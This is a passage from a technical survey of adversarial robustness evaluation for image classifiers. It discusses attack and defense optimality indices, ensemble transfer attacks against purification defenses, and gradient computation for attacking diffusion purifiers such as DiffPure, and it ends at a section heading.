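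$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho_a$ is robust accuracy under attack $a$, $\rho_*$ is robust accuracy on the frontier, and $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy. The smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero is $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which is 8 levels in the example. An attack that breaks nothing leaves an area of $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ under its curve, so the numerator is the area the attack removes and the denominator is the area the best of the pool removes.

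The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest perturbation found for each picture, with sizes capped at $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and pictures that the model already misclassifies counted as 0. Attack A therefore scores (8 − 5.33)/(8 − 4.33), or 73%, and B scores 82%.

The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose a third attack finds a perturbation of 1 level for picture 1 and does no better than A and B on the others. The frontier's average falls to 4.00, and the scores of A and B fall to 67% and 75%, although neither attack has changed. Even a score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better on any picture, since all of them could miss the same adversarial examples.

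Cinà and colleagues also introduced the index, which they called "local optimality". They found that an attack's score also depends on its implementation. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in one software library's version and 39.1% in the original code. The two versions used different losses by default.

### Spending a fixed number of queries

Scionis and colleagues look for an ensemble whose curve is as close as possible to the frontier for a given number of queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the model. Their method is greedy, like AutoAE, but it measures gain by AOI, averaged over a set of training models. For an attack that currently has $q$ queries, raising its share to $\hat{q}$ has the value

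$$\frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}_{\text{new}} - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}_{\text{old}}}{\hat{q} - q}$$

At each step, the algorithm makes the most valuable increase, stopping when it reaches the limit or no increase helps. Extending a run uses only the extra queries, whereas AutoAE counts a longer run in full when it adds one. The algorithm has no published guarantee like AutoAE's. Taking the best result for each picture makes the AOI submodular in the same way, but extra rules, such as allowing a restart only after the attack's basic run, complicate the argument.

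The pool contains seven kinds of minimum-norm attack, with versions that start from random points or target one of the nine most likely wrong classes. One is a new version of APGD that changes the perturbation budget as it runs, lowering it after a success and raising it otherwise. Each run can use at most 1,000 queries. The algorithm built ensembles for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. In the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, almost three quarters of the queries go to random restarts.

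### Tests on 30 models

The study covers 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to build the ensembles and held out the other 13 for testing. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they tested ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. AutoAttack gives one point on the curve per run, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. The results below are for the 13 held-out models and omit ℓ0, for which they had no AutoAttack results.

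| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AOI, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average AOI, ensemble with 12,000 queries | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Models where it is at least as strong at the usual ε | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles' AOI on the held-out models was within 0.4 points of their AOI on the training models, so the choice of attacks generalized well. The advantage over AutoAttack is clearest for ℓ2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat it on 12 models.

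For ℓ∞ the average advantage is about a third of a point, and some of it could come from drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points. The comparison also favors the new ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool that supplied their attacks. If AutoAttack finds an adversarial example that the whole pool misses, the frontier doesn't change. This may have happened, since AutoAttack was the stronger of the two at the usual ℓ∞ budget on eight of the 13 models.

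The new ensembles do not always use fewer queries than AutoAttack either. AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, so at the usual ℓ∞ budget it averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on any held-out model. The 12,000-query ensemble therefore uses more queries to produce a score at one budget and, under ℓ∞, is slightly weaker. It is more efficient for measuring the whole curve, which would take many runs of AutoAttack.

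The smaller ensembles can save time by ruling out weak models. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. This assumes that the older model's score is reliable, since a stronger attack could lower that curve too. A good score after a short attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), 17 of 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points under a deeper evaluation.

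### Ranking defenses by their whole curves

Scionis and colleagues also want to rank models without choosing an ε. For each picture, they find the model that needs the largest perturbation before it makes an error, according to their 12,000-query ensemble. These perturbations define the defense frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each picture as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model $f$ is

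$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

Since the area is an average perturbation size, ranking models by DOI is the same as ranking them by the average size of the smallest perturbations that fool them. The model in the earlier example had frontier sizes of 2, 3 and 8 levels. If a second model has sizes of 5, 4 and 3, the defense frontier is 5, 4 and 8. The first model's DOI is then 13/17, or 76%, and the second's is 12/17, or 71%. But at a budget of 3.5 levels, the second model gets two pictures right and the first only one. The first model ranks higher because one of its pictures is very hard to attack.

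DOI gives every budget the same weight, including budgets so far above the usual one that the correct label may change. It removes the need to choose one ε, but the curve is more useful for someone who cares mostly about small perturbations.

### How unstable are rankings at one ε?

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 models changed rank by at least five places under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten changed by at least two under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. But they report observing only one ℓ∞ pair that changes order beyond the usual budget.

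These results are compatible because they cover different ranges of budgets. The rank shifts include every change between the smallest and the largest budget, while the figure leaves out pairs that change order below the usual budget. Many changes are expected at small budgets, where the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. The single pair can't explain the shifts on ImageNet. Ignoring ties, a model can move two places only by changing order with at least two others, so if ten models do so, at least ten pairs must change order.

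The figure may also be incomplete. A CIFAR-10 network from Gowal et al. has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, lower than two others at 67.9% and 67.8%. But its ℓ∞ DOI is the highest, at 87.7% against their 83.8% and 83.7%, so its curve must be above theirs at some budgets. If those were all below 8/255, it would have to lead by an average of about three points or more there, despite trailing at 8/255 itself. It more likely overtakes them at larger budgets.

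How much this matters depends on which models are compared. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained only for ℓ∞, no model moves more than two places between the ranking at 8/255 and the DOI ranking. Among the ten ImageNet models, the largest move is three places, for a model that led at 4/255 by a single image. Of the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, only two swap places under ℓ2, and they differed by one image at ε = 0.5.

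The models that shift most in rank under ℓ2 were trained for other norms. One trained for ℓ1 ranks 14th at ε = 0.5 but third by DOI. A score at the usual budget therefore seems adequate for ranking models trained for the norm being tested, except when their scores are close, but much less adequate for comparing different kinds of training.

The choice of norm can matter even more than the choice of ε. The network from Gowal et al. that ranks first under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half of the CIFAR-10 models under each of the other three norms. The model trained for ℓ1 is in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞.

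DOI scores depend on the pool of defenses, just as AOI scores depend on the pool of attacks. Adding a model that is unusually robust on some pictures raises the defense frontier and lowers every other model's score without changing their order. All 30 models in the study are classifiers trained to be robust, and none is a purification defense. The attack pool is also poorly suited to testing purifiers because it contains only gradient attacks.

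## What does an attack built on several surrogate models measure?

Transfer attacks are a popular test for purification defenses because the defenses' gradients are hard to compute and the attacker needs gradients only from the surrogate models. Researchers often attack several surrogates at once to make success on an unseen target more likely.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares the same attack with one surrogate and with two. The targets included two purifiers often used in transfer tests. HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser) cleans the image with a network trained to keep a classifier's features or logits close to those for the clean image. NRP (neural representation purifier) was trained without labels to restore the deep features of a perturbed image to those of the clean one. With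 the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on 77.0% of images against HGD and 61.0% against NRP. Adding Inception-v4 with equal weight raised these figures to 90.8% and 73.0%.

### Why fooling several models helps

In 2019, Demontis, Melis and colleagues linked the transfer of attacks between models to how closely the models' gradients align. If roughly the same small change to an image raises the loss of two models the most, an attack on one also raises the loss of the other.

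A simplified calculation shows why averaging over surrogates improves the alignment. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a part $c$ that all models share and a part $r$ that is peculiar to the model. Suppose also that the peculiar parts have equal length and are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. Averaging the gradients of $K$ surrogates keeps $c$ whole, while the peculiar parts partly cancel. The cosine between this average and the gradient of an unseen model is

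$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2/K}\;\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}}$$

If $r$ is three times as long as $c$, the cosine is 0.10 with one surrogate and 0.18 with four. It can never exceed 0.32, however many surrogates the attacker adds, because averaging the surrogates' gradients does not remove the part specific to the target's gradient. Even 0.10 is far above chance. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and two unrelated gradients with that many components would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero.

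The peculiar parts are not really independent, since networks of the same type share many of them. A varied set of surrogates should therefore work better than a uniform one. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, tested this with an ensemble attack on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. With only convolutional surrogates, the attack succeeded on 41.8% of images against other convolutional networks but on 13.4% against vision transformers. With two surrogates of each type, the rates were 51.0% and 46.7%.

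The number of surrogates also affects the success rate. In the same study, plain averaging had a mean success rate over 17 undefended targets of 56.4% with four surrogates, 66.4% with six and 72.0% with eight. A little of the last increase is not transfer, because one of the eight surrogates, ConViT-B, is also one of the targets.

### Three ways to fuse the models

An attacker can combine the surrogates at different points in the computation. Liu, Chen, Liu and Song averaged the models' predicted probabilities in their 2017 paper *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. In 2018, Dong, Liao and colleagues added two alternatives, averaging the logits or averaging the losses. Let $z_k$ be the logits of surrogate $k$, $p_{k,y}$ the probability it gives to the correct class $y$, and $w_k$ its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The three losses are

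$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\,p_{k,y}$$

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,z_k\Big)\Big]_y$$

$$L_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

They direct the attack at different models, even though they look similar. In this example, two surrogates have equal weights and choose between two classes. Model A still gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, while model B already misclassifies the image and gives the correct class 0.01. The last two columns show, for each model, how fast the fused loss rises as the correct class's lead over the other class shrinks.

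| What is averaged | Fused loss | Pull on A (still correct) | Pull on B (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Logits | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Losses | 2.36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Averaging the losses directs the attack mostly at the model that is already wrong. Averaging the probabilities favors the model that is still right, but this effect fades if that model becomes almost certain of the correct label. Averaging the logits targets the correct label's lead in both models equally, but a model with larger logits has more influence on the average even if its weight is the same.

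Dong and colleagues also introduced the momentum update that most later transfer attacks use:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = P_S\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the accumulated gradient, $\mu$ sets how much of it is kept at each step, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $P_S$ is the projection back into the allowed region. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale, so one very large gradient can't dominate the rest. With $\mu = 1$, a common setting, every past gradient has the same weight as the latest one. APGD also uses momentum, but it carries over part of the previous move rather than the accumulated gradient.

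Adding momentum to iterative FGSM helps a lot against models other than the surrogate, but hardly matters on the surrogate itself, where iterative FGSM already succeeds almost every time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the success rate of attacks built on ResNet-50 alone from 36.5% to 57.9% against VGG-16, and from 7.5% to 14.5% against a vision transformer.

### Alternatives to plain averaging

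Later methods try to handle surrogates whose gradients conflict. SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) first computes the average gradient, then takes inner steps that each use the gradient of one randomly chosen surrogate. From each inner gradient, it subtracts the difference between that surrogate's gradient and the average at the start of the inner steps. AdaEA uses a single weighted average, adjusts the weights during the attack according to how much each surrogate contributes, and filters out parts of the gradients that conflict between surrogates.

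CWA (common weakness attack) searches for a perturbation in a flat region of the loss, where small further changes have little effect, and favors regions where the best perturbations for the different surrogates lie close together. SMER updates the image on one surrogate at a time to preserve the differences between surrogates, and uses reinforcement learning to set how much each one counts. MBA (more Bayesian attack) builds its ensemble from a single surrogate. It fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a probability distribution over the network's weights, draws several networks from that distribution, and maximizes their average loss. This takes much less computation than training several networks from scratch.

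### The benchmark of February 2026

Wang and colleagues compared these methods under the same settings because many papers had tested their attacks against weak or unsuitable baselines. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of ε = 16/255, and ten steps of 1.6/255, so a color value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. The surrogates were four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The other targets were four undefended transformers and five defenses, including HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model.

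The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column leaves out the four surrogates.

| Method | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Average, 13 models | Average, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.0 | 93.8 | 20.6 | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| MBA | 90.8 | 82.3 | 24.8 | 74.1 | 63.0 |
| AdaEA | 66.3 | 95.5 | 20.7 | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| SVRE | 58.6 | 95.2 | 17.4 | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| SMER | 62.0 | 90.7 | 17.4 | 65.3 | 51.7 |
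| CWA | 42.7 | 96.0 | 16.9 | 59.7 | 43.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that plain averaging, which weights all surrogates equally, is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it. Their results don't support this. Of those four, only AdaEA scores higher on average than plain averaging, by 0.3 points across all 13 models or 0.4 points with the surrogates excluded. Most of that lead comes from HGD alone. MBA is clearly better than plain averaging, but it adds variety to the surrogates instead of adjusting their weights.

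The published average also combines white-box success on the surrogates with transfer success on other models. White-box success is close to 100% for nearly every method, so including four surrogates raises the averages by 11 to 17 points and shrinks the differences between methods.

In the same benchmark, the momentum attack built on ResNet-50 alone succeeded on 17.9% of images against HGD, 58.5% against NRP and 13.3% against DiffPure. Using four surrogates instead of one added 45 points for HGD and 35 for NRP, but only 7 for DiffPure. Against an adversarially trained classifier, it raised the success rate only from 40.6% to 43.4%. Most of that 43.4% is probably not due to the attack, because the success rate counts every wrong label, including those the classifier would have given to the clean images. Even the weakest untargeted attacks in the benchmark score 38% or more against this classifier.

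DiffPure is more vulnerable to transfer attacks than a success rate of 20.6% might suggest. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, succeeded against it on 88.9% of images with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. OPS averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. The images, the budget and the defense were the same, so the entire difference came from the attack, and the better algorithm helped far more than three additional surrogates did.

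### NAMEA: attacking where a model is not looking

Zou and colleagues designed a newer ensemble attack, NAMEA, for surrogates of different architectures. They observed that convolutional networks and transformers often rely on different areas of an image. When they replaced the areas most important to a small convolutional network with noise, accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers. Areas that matter little to one type of surrogate may therefore matter to a target of the other type.

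Each of NAMEA's ten iterations has two parts, with 16 inner steps in each:

1. Take ordinary gradient steps, each on one randomly chosen surrogate.
2. Starting again from the same image, find the area most important to the chosen surrogate, cover it with random noise, and take a gradient step using what remains.

The attack then adds the final gradients of the two parts, using the second only outside the important area, and updates the image with the sum. The surrogates were two small transformers and two convolutional networks, and the budget was 8/255, half the benchmark's. The table gives success rates in percent for attacks that also used momentum and randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient.

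| Method | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Average, 9 defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.7 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 42.4 |
| AdaEA | 40.1 | 17.6 | 22.2 | 40.6 |
| SMER | 61.9 | 27.0 | 39.9 | 56.8 |
| NAMEA | 71.4 | 31.6 | 50.3 | 63.3 |

NAMEA roughly doubled the success rate of plain averaging against DiffPure, but some of that advantage may come from extra computation. NAMEA computes 320 gradients per image for the attack steps alone, compared with 40 for plain averaging, and its running time is 0.91 seconds per image, compared with 0.03. SMER is a fairer comparison because it takes 0.70 seconds per image, and NAMEA's success rate against DiffPure is still 10 points higher than SMER's.

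The resizing and padding mattered at least as much as the ensemble method. Without them, NAMEA with momentum succeeded on 20.0% of images against DiffPure, less than plain averaging achieved with them. Removing momentum as well lowered NAMEA's success rate to 10.7%.

These results rank the methods differently from the 2026 benchmark. SMER is well ahead of plain averaging here but slightly behind it there, while AdaEA is behind plain averaging here and ahead of it there. The order of the defenses also changes. Plain averaging succeeded more often against NRP than against HGD in the benchmark (93.8% vs. 63.0%), but less often in Zou's tests (21.6% vs. 43.7%). The studies differ in budget, surrogates and base attack, and perhaps in the classifier behind each purifier. In the benchmark, CWA had the highest success of the six methods against NRP but the lowest average success against the other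 eight targets, so success against NRP seems to be a poor guide to general transfer.

### Could a large perturbation explain the success?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues question the usual budget of 16/255 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). A change this large can damage an image's content enough to lower the accuracy of many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. In an untargeted attack, every resulting mistake counts as a success.

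Other results give some reason to worry that the changes to the images are easy to notice. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) showed adversarial and clean images to eight people and asked whether each was original. The participants judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two pixel-based transfer attacks. The correct label may still be obvious in such an image.

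Their own attack succeeded on 63.9% of images against DiffPure using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and on 88.1% using VGG-16. It searches the internal codes of an image generator instead of pixel values, which produces smooth changes that a purifier has trouble separating from the picture. The attack penalizes changes beyond 16/255 but doesn't forbid them. Its images have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, while an image whose pixel changes all stay within the limit must have at least 24.0. Some of the images therefore exceed the limit, and the success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that stay within it.

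Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose a stricter protocol to separate the effects of shared weaknesses from those of distortion. Its main test uses untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255 and includes only images that every surrogate and target classifies correctly before the attack. With an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average transfer success of OPS against three other undefended classifiers fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255, although OPS still fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of images.

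This drop doesn't prove that distortion caused the earlier success, because a smaller budget also leaves less room to exploit weaknesses the models share. Perturbation size alone is not enough, since ordinary PGD on the same surrogate had only 6.2% transfer success at 16/255. The pattern also matters, but it is still an open question whether an effective pattern exploits a specific weakness or just disrupts the image more efficiently.

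Targeted attacks help answer this question because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, plain averaging with 300 iterations produced the chosen label on about 99% of images for three of the four surrogates. Against HGD, NRP and DiffPure, it succeeded on at most 0.1% of images. The 93.8% against NRP therefore shows that the defense fails to preserve the correct label, but not that an attacker without access can control its output.

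### Transfer from one purifier to another

An attacker who expects a purifier can include one in the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with PGDTransfer, which runs PGD through a diffusion purifier (DDIM) followed by an ordinary ResNet-50. The purifier uses only three denoising steps, so computing its gradient takes little memory. At each of 40 iterations, the attack averages over five random runs (EOT). It then applies the finished images unchanged to eight other purifiers, ranging from simple blurring and JPEG compression to long diffusion processes.

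| Target at ε = 4/255 | PGD on the classifier alone | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The reported average transfer success of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier, at 87.6%. The average over the eight purifiers is 79.5%. At 16/255, the usual budget, PGDTransfer succeeded on every image against every target, so a test at that budget could not have distinguished the purifiers. The targeted version at the same budget produced the chosen wrong label on 66.0% of images against DiffPure, a result that distortion can't easily explain.

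PGDTransfer uses one surrogate purifier and one classifier, so it is not an ensemble attack. The surrogate's ResNet-50 has the same weights as the one that classifies images after each target purifier. The attacker therefore has full knowledge of the classifier and has to guess only the purifier.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the purifier's contribution, and they show that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee success. With a mean filter as the surrogate purifier, the attack succeeded on 100% of images against a Gaussian filter but only 7.4% against DiffPure. The results are good evidence that the evaluated purifiers leave similar perturbations in place, provided the surrogate purifier is strong enough. They don't show how often the attack would work against a purifier in front of an unknown classifier.

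The choice of images is also a problem. If every system classified all the images correctly beforehand, the deterministic purifiers should have a clean accuracy of 100%, but the mean filter is listed at 87.0% and JPEG compression at 89.4%. Either these figures come from other images, or the images were selected without checking that the purifiers classified them correctly. In the second case, up to 13 points of the mean filter's 94.2% could be ordinary mistakes. For DiffPure, whose listed clean accuracy is 95.2%, the possible error is about 5 points.

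### Why transfer success cannot stand for white-box robustness

As with any attack, a high transfer success rate is strong evidence against a defense at the budget tested, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker used the wrong surrogates or a weak algorithm.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues made a direct comparison on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, using the same PGD attack at ε = 4/255. The last column gives the highest success rate among attacks built on the other three classifiers.

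| Target | White-box success | Best transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 5.4% |

Transfer attacks found fewer than a third of the failures that a ten-step white-box attack found. Transfer alone would suggest that ViT-B has a robust accuracy of at least 86%, but the white-box attack had already reduced it to 58%. These classifiers have usable gradients, so there is no reason to use the weaker transfer test instead of a white-box attack.

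When a defense masks its gradients, transferred examples can outperform attacks run directly on the model, as they outperformed AutoAttack on the stable neural ODE. Transfer attacks are therefore a useful addition to a white-box evaluation, but they can't replace one that adapts to the defense.

Attack success against DiffPure depends heavily on the attacker's resources. Plain averaging over four ordinary classifiers succeeded on 20.6% of images at a perturbation budget of 16/255. PGDTransfer, which used a surrogate purifier and the target's own classifier, succeeded on 63.6% at only 4/255. Both figures depend on the attack as well as on DiffPure, so the lower one would be a poor basis for calling DiffPure robust.

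Transfer rates are better for estimating the risk from an attacker who has no access. Zou and colleagues sent 100 of NAMEA's images to each of three commercial image-recognition services. The correct label was missing from the top five answers for 55% of the images at Google, 53% at Alibaba and 64% at Baidu. These results give some indication of how exposed those services were to this attack in 2025, but an attacker with better surrogates could succeed more often against them.

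## Why does AutoAttack miss weaknesses in purification defenses?

A white-box attack on a purification defense has to account for how the purifier will transform a change to the picture. AutoAttack can do this well when the purifier is deterministic and the evaluator supplies correct gradients. Against DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, AutoAttack left robust accuracy about 17 points higher than a carefully configured PGD attack did. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD on adversarially trained classifiers.

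### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. In training, the model receives clean pictures with noise added and learns to predict the noise. DiffPure processes an incoming picture in three stages:

1. Add as much random noise as the model's own noising process would add in $t^*$ steps.
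2. Remove the noise step by step with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first stage needs only one calculation:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the input image, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ grows. At each step of the second stage, a neural network estimates the noise in the current image, and the process removes a little of it. The original sampling method, DDPM, also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise at each step. A later method, DDIM, adds none and can finish in fewer, longer steps.

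The idea behind diffusion purification is that noisy adversarial pictures look much like noisy clean ones, so removing the noise should give a clean picture in both cases. The perturbation survives if too little noise is added, but too much noise destroys the content of the picture, and the diffusion model may fill in something else. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a five-step DDIM purifier. Raising $t^*$, which sets the amount of noise, from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Lee and Kim tried values up to 300 and found that robust accuracy also began to fall after 200.

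DiffPure uses $t^*$ = 100 out of 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With a common noise schedule, $\bar\alpha$ is then about 0.90. If color values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the perturbation shifts each value by at most 0.06. Much of the perturbation can still survive the noise because it is one coordinated pattern across 3,072 values. Along the direction of that pattern, a full-strength perturbation moves the image by 3.3, while the noise typically moves it by only 0.32. The diffusion model has to remove whatever survives.

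### Memory and randomness

A diffusion purifier is hard to attack partly because its computation is so long. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, works backward from the loss and needs the intermediate results of every layer. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers 100 times in a row, and the memory required grows with each run. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB.

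The second obstacle is randomness. DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so both the gradient and the success of a perturbation can change between runs.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds a third obstacle, which is that gradients can vanish or explode during backpropagation through thousands of layers. Some later evidence suggests that this problem is less serious than it sounds. When Li and colleagues computed exact gradients for a DDIM purifier, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. If the longer chain had degraded the gradient, the attack should have been weaker and robust accuracy higher with 100 steps.

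### Four ways to compute the gradient

Suppose the purifier has $n$ steps, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified picture. The gradient with respect to the original picture is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, g$$

where the matrix $J_i$ records how each output value of step $i$ responds to each of its input values. Attacks on purifiers differ mainly in what they do with this product of matrices.

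**BPDA** runs the real purifier forward but, in its usual form, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This takes almost no memory, but the attack then uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes. Suppose a purifier lets through 5% of any change in one direction and 80% in another, and the classifier's gradient in these directions is (3, 1). The true gradient is (0.15, 0.8). A small ℓ2 step along (3, 1) raises the loss less than half as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

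**The adjoint method** treats the purifier as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. It doesn't have to store intermediate results, so its memory use stays nearly constant. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver makes small errors at each step. These can accumulate, and the attack may then use a gradient that doesn't match the purifier that actually runs. The DiffPure paper used this method in its own evaluation.

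Lee and Kim proposed attacking diffusion purifiers through a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The gradient is exact for the shortened process but only approximate for the full one, and the attack weakens if the two processes behave too differently. The evaluator still has to test the resulting adversarial images on the full purifier.

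**Checkpointing** stores only the image produced at each step. During the backward pass, it works through the steps in reverse order, recomputing each step's intermediate results, using them for the gradient, and then deleting them. The stored images are tiny compared with the network's intermediate results, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. Every step has to run a second time, but the gradient is exact apart from rounding. However, it is exact only for the random numbers drawn on that run, so the attack can still fail if it averages over too few runs or stops too soon.

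The table shows how much these choices matter. All results come from Lee and Kim, who attacked CIFAR-10 purifiers at ε = 8/255. The second purifier is a variant of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes ten steps, few enough for exact backpropagation.

| Purifier | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | BPDA | none | 81.45% |
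| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 4 | 62.93% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate process | 20 | 46.84% |
| Variant, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Variant, 10 steps | Surrogate process | 4 | 36.41% |
| Variant, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 35.96% |

The variant gives the cleanest comparison because the purifier, the attack and the number of steps were the same for the adjoint and exact gradients, so the adjoint method alone accounts for the 34.5-point difference. On the variant, the surrogate process came within half a point of the exact gradient, but four steps were too few on DiffPure itself.

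A surrogate process doesn't have to copy the purifier closely. When Lee and Kim attacked a DDPM purifier through a DDIM surrogate, or the reverse, robust accuracy was only about two or three points higher than under an attack that used the matching method. With purifiers that repeat the noising and denoising cycle three or five times, an attack through two or three cycles did better than one that matched the full number.

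Exact gradients still seem to have an advantage on the original DiffPure. With a larger classifier, Lee and Kim measured 51.13% robust accuracy using their surrogate, while Li and colleagues measured 45.83% using exact gradients computed with checkpointing. The two groups may have used different test images, which could explain part of the difference.

### Averaging over random runs

EOT deals with the randomness by averaging the gradients from $K$ runs of the defense at each step of the attack:

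$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x;\omega_k)),\,y\big)$$

Here $P$ is the purifier, $f$ is the classifier, and $\omega_k$ stands for the random numbers drawn on run $k$. Averaging 20 runs reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging gradients over several runs in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using 20 steps of PGD. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 69.04% when each gradient came from a single run and 55.96% when it was averaged over ten. The three other diffusion purifiers they tested also lost 12 to 13 points. Averaging over more runs eventually stops helping the attack. Li and colleagues used 20 runs per gradient and 200 PGD steps, and doubling either number made no clear difference.

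EOT multiplies the already large amount of computation an attack needs. With 100 denoising steps, 20 runs per gradient and 200 PGD steps, attacking one image requires 400,000 passes through the diffusion model's network, not counting those for the backward computation. Lee and Kim estimate that even with 30 passes per run, one experiment takes almost ten days on an A100, a data-center GPU. This helps explain why evaluators used approximations that require less computation.

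### AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses

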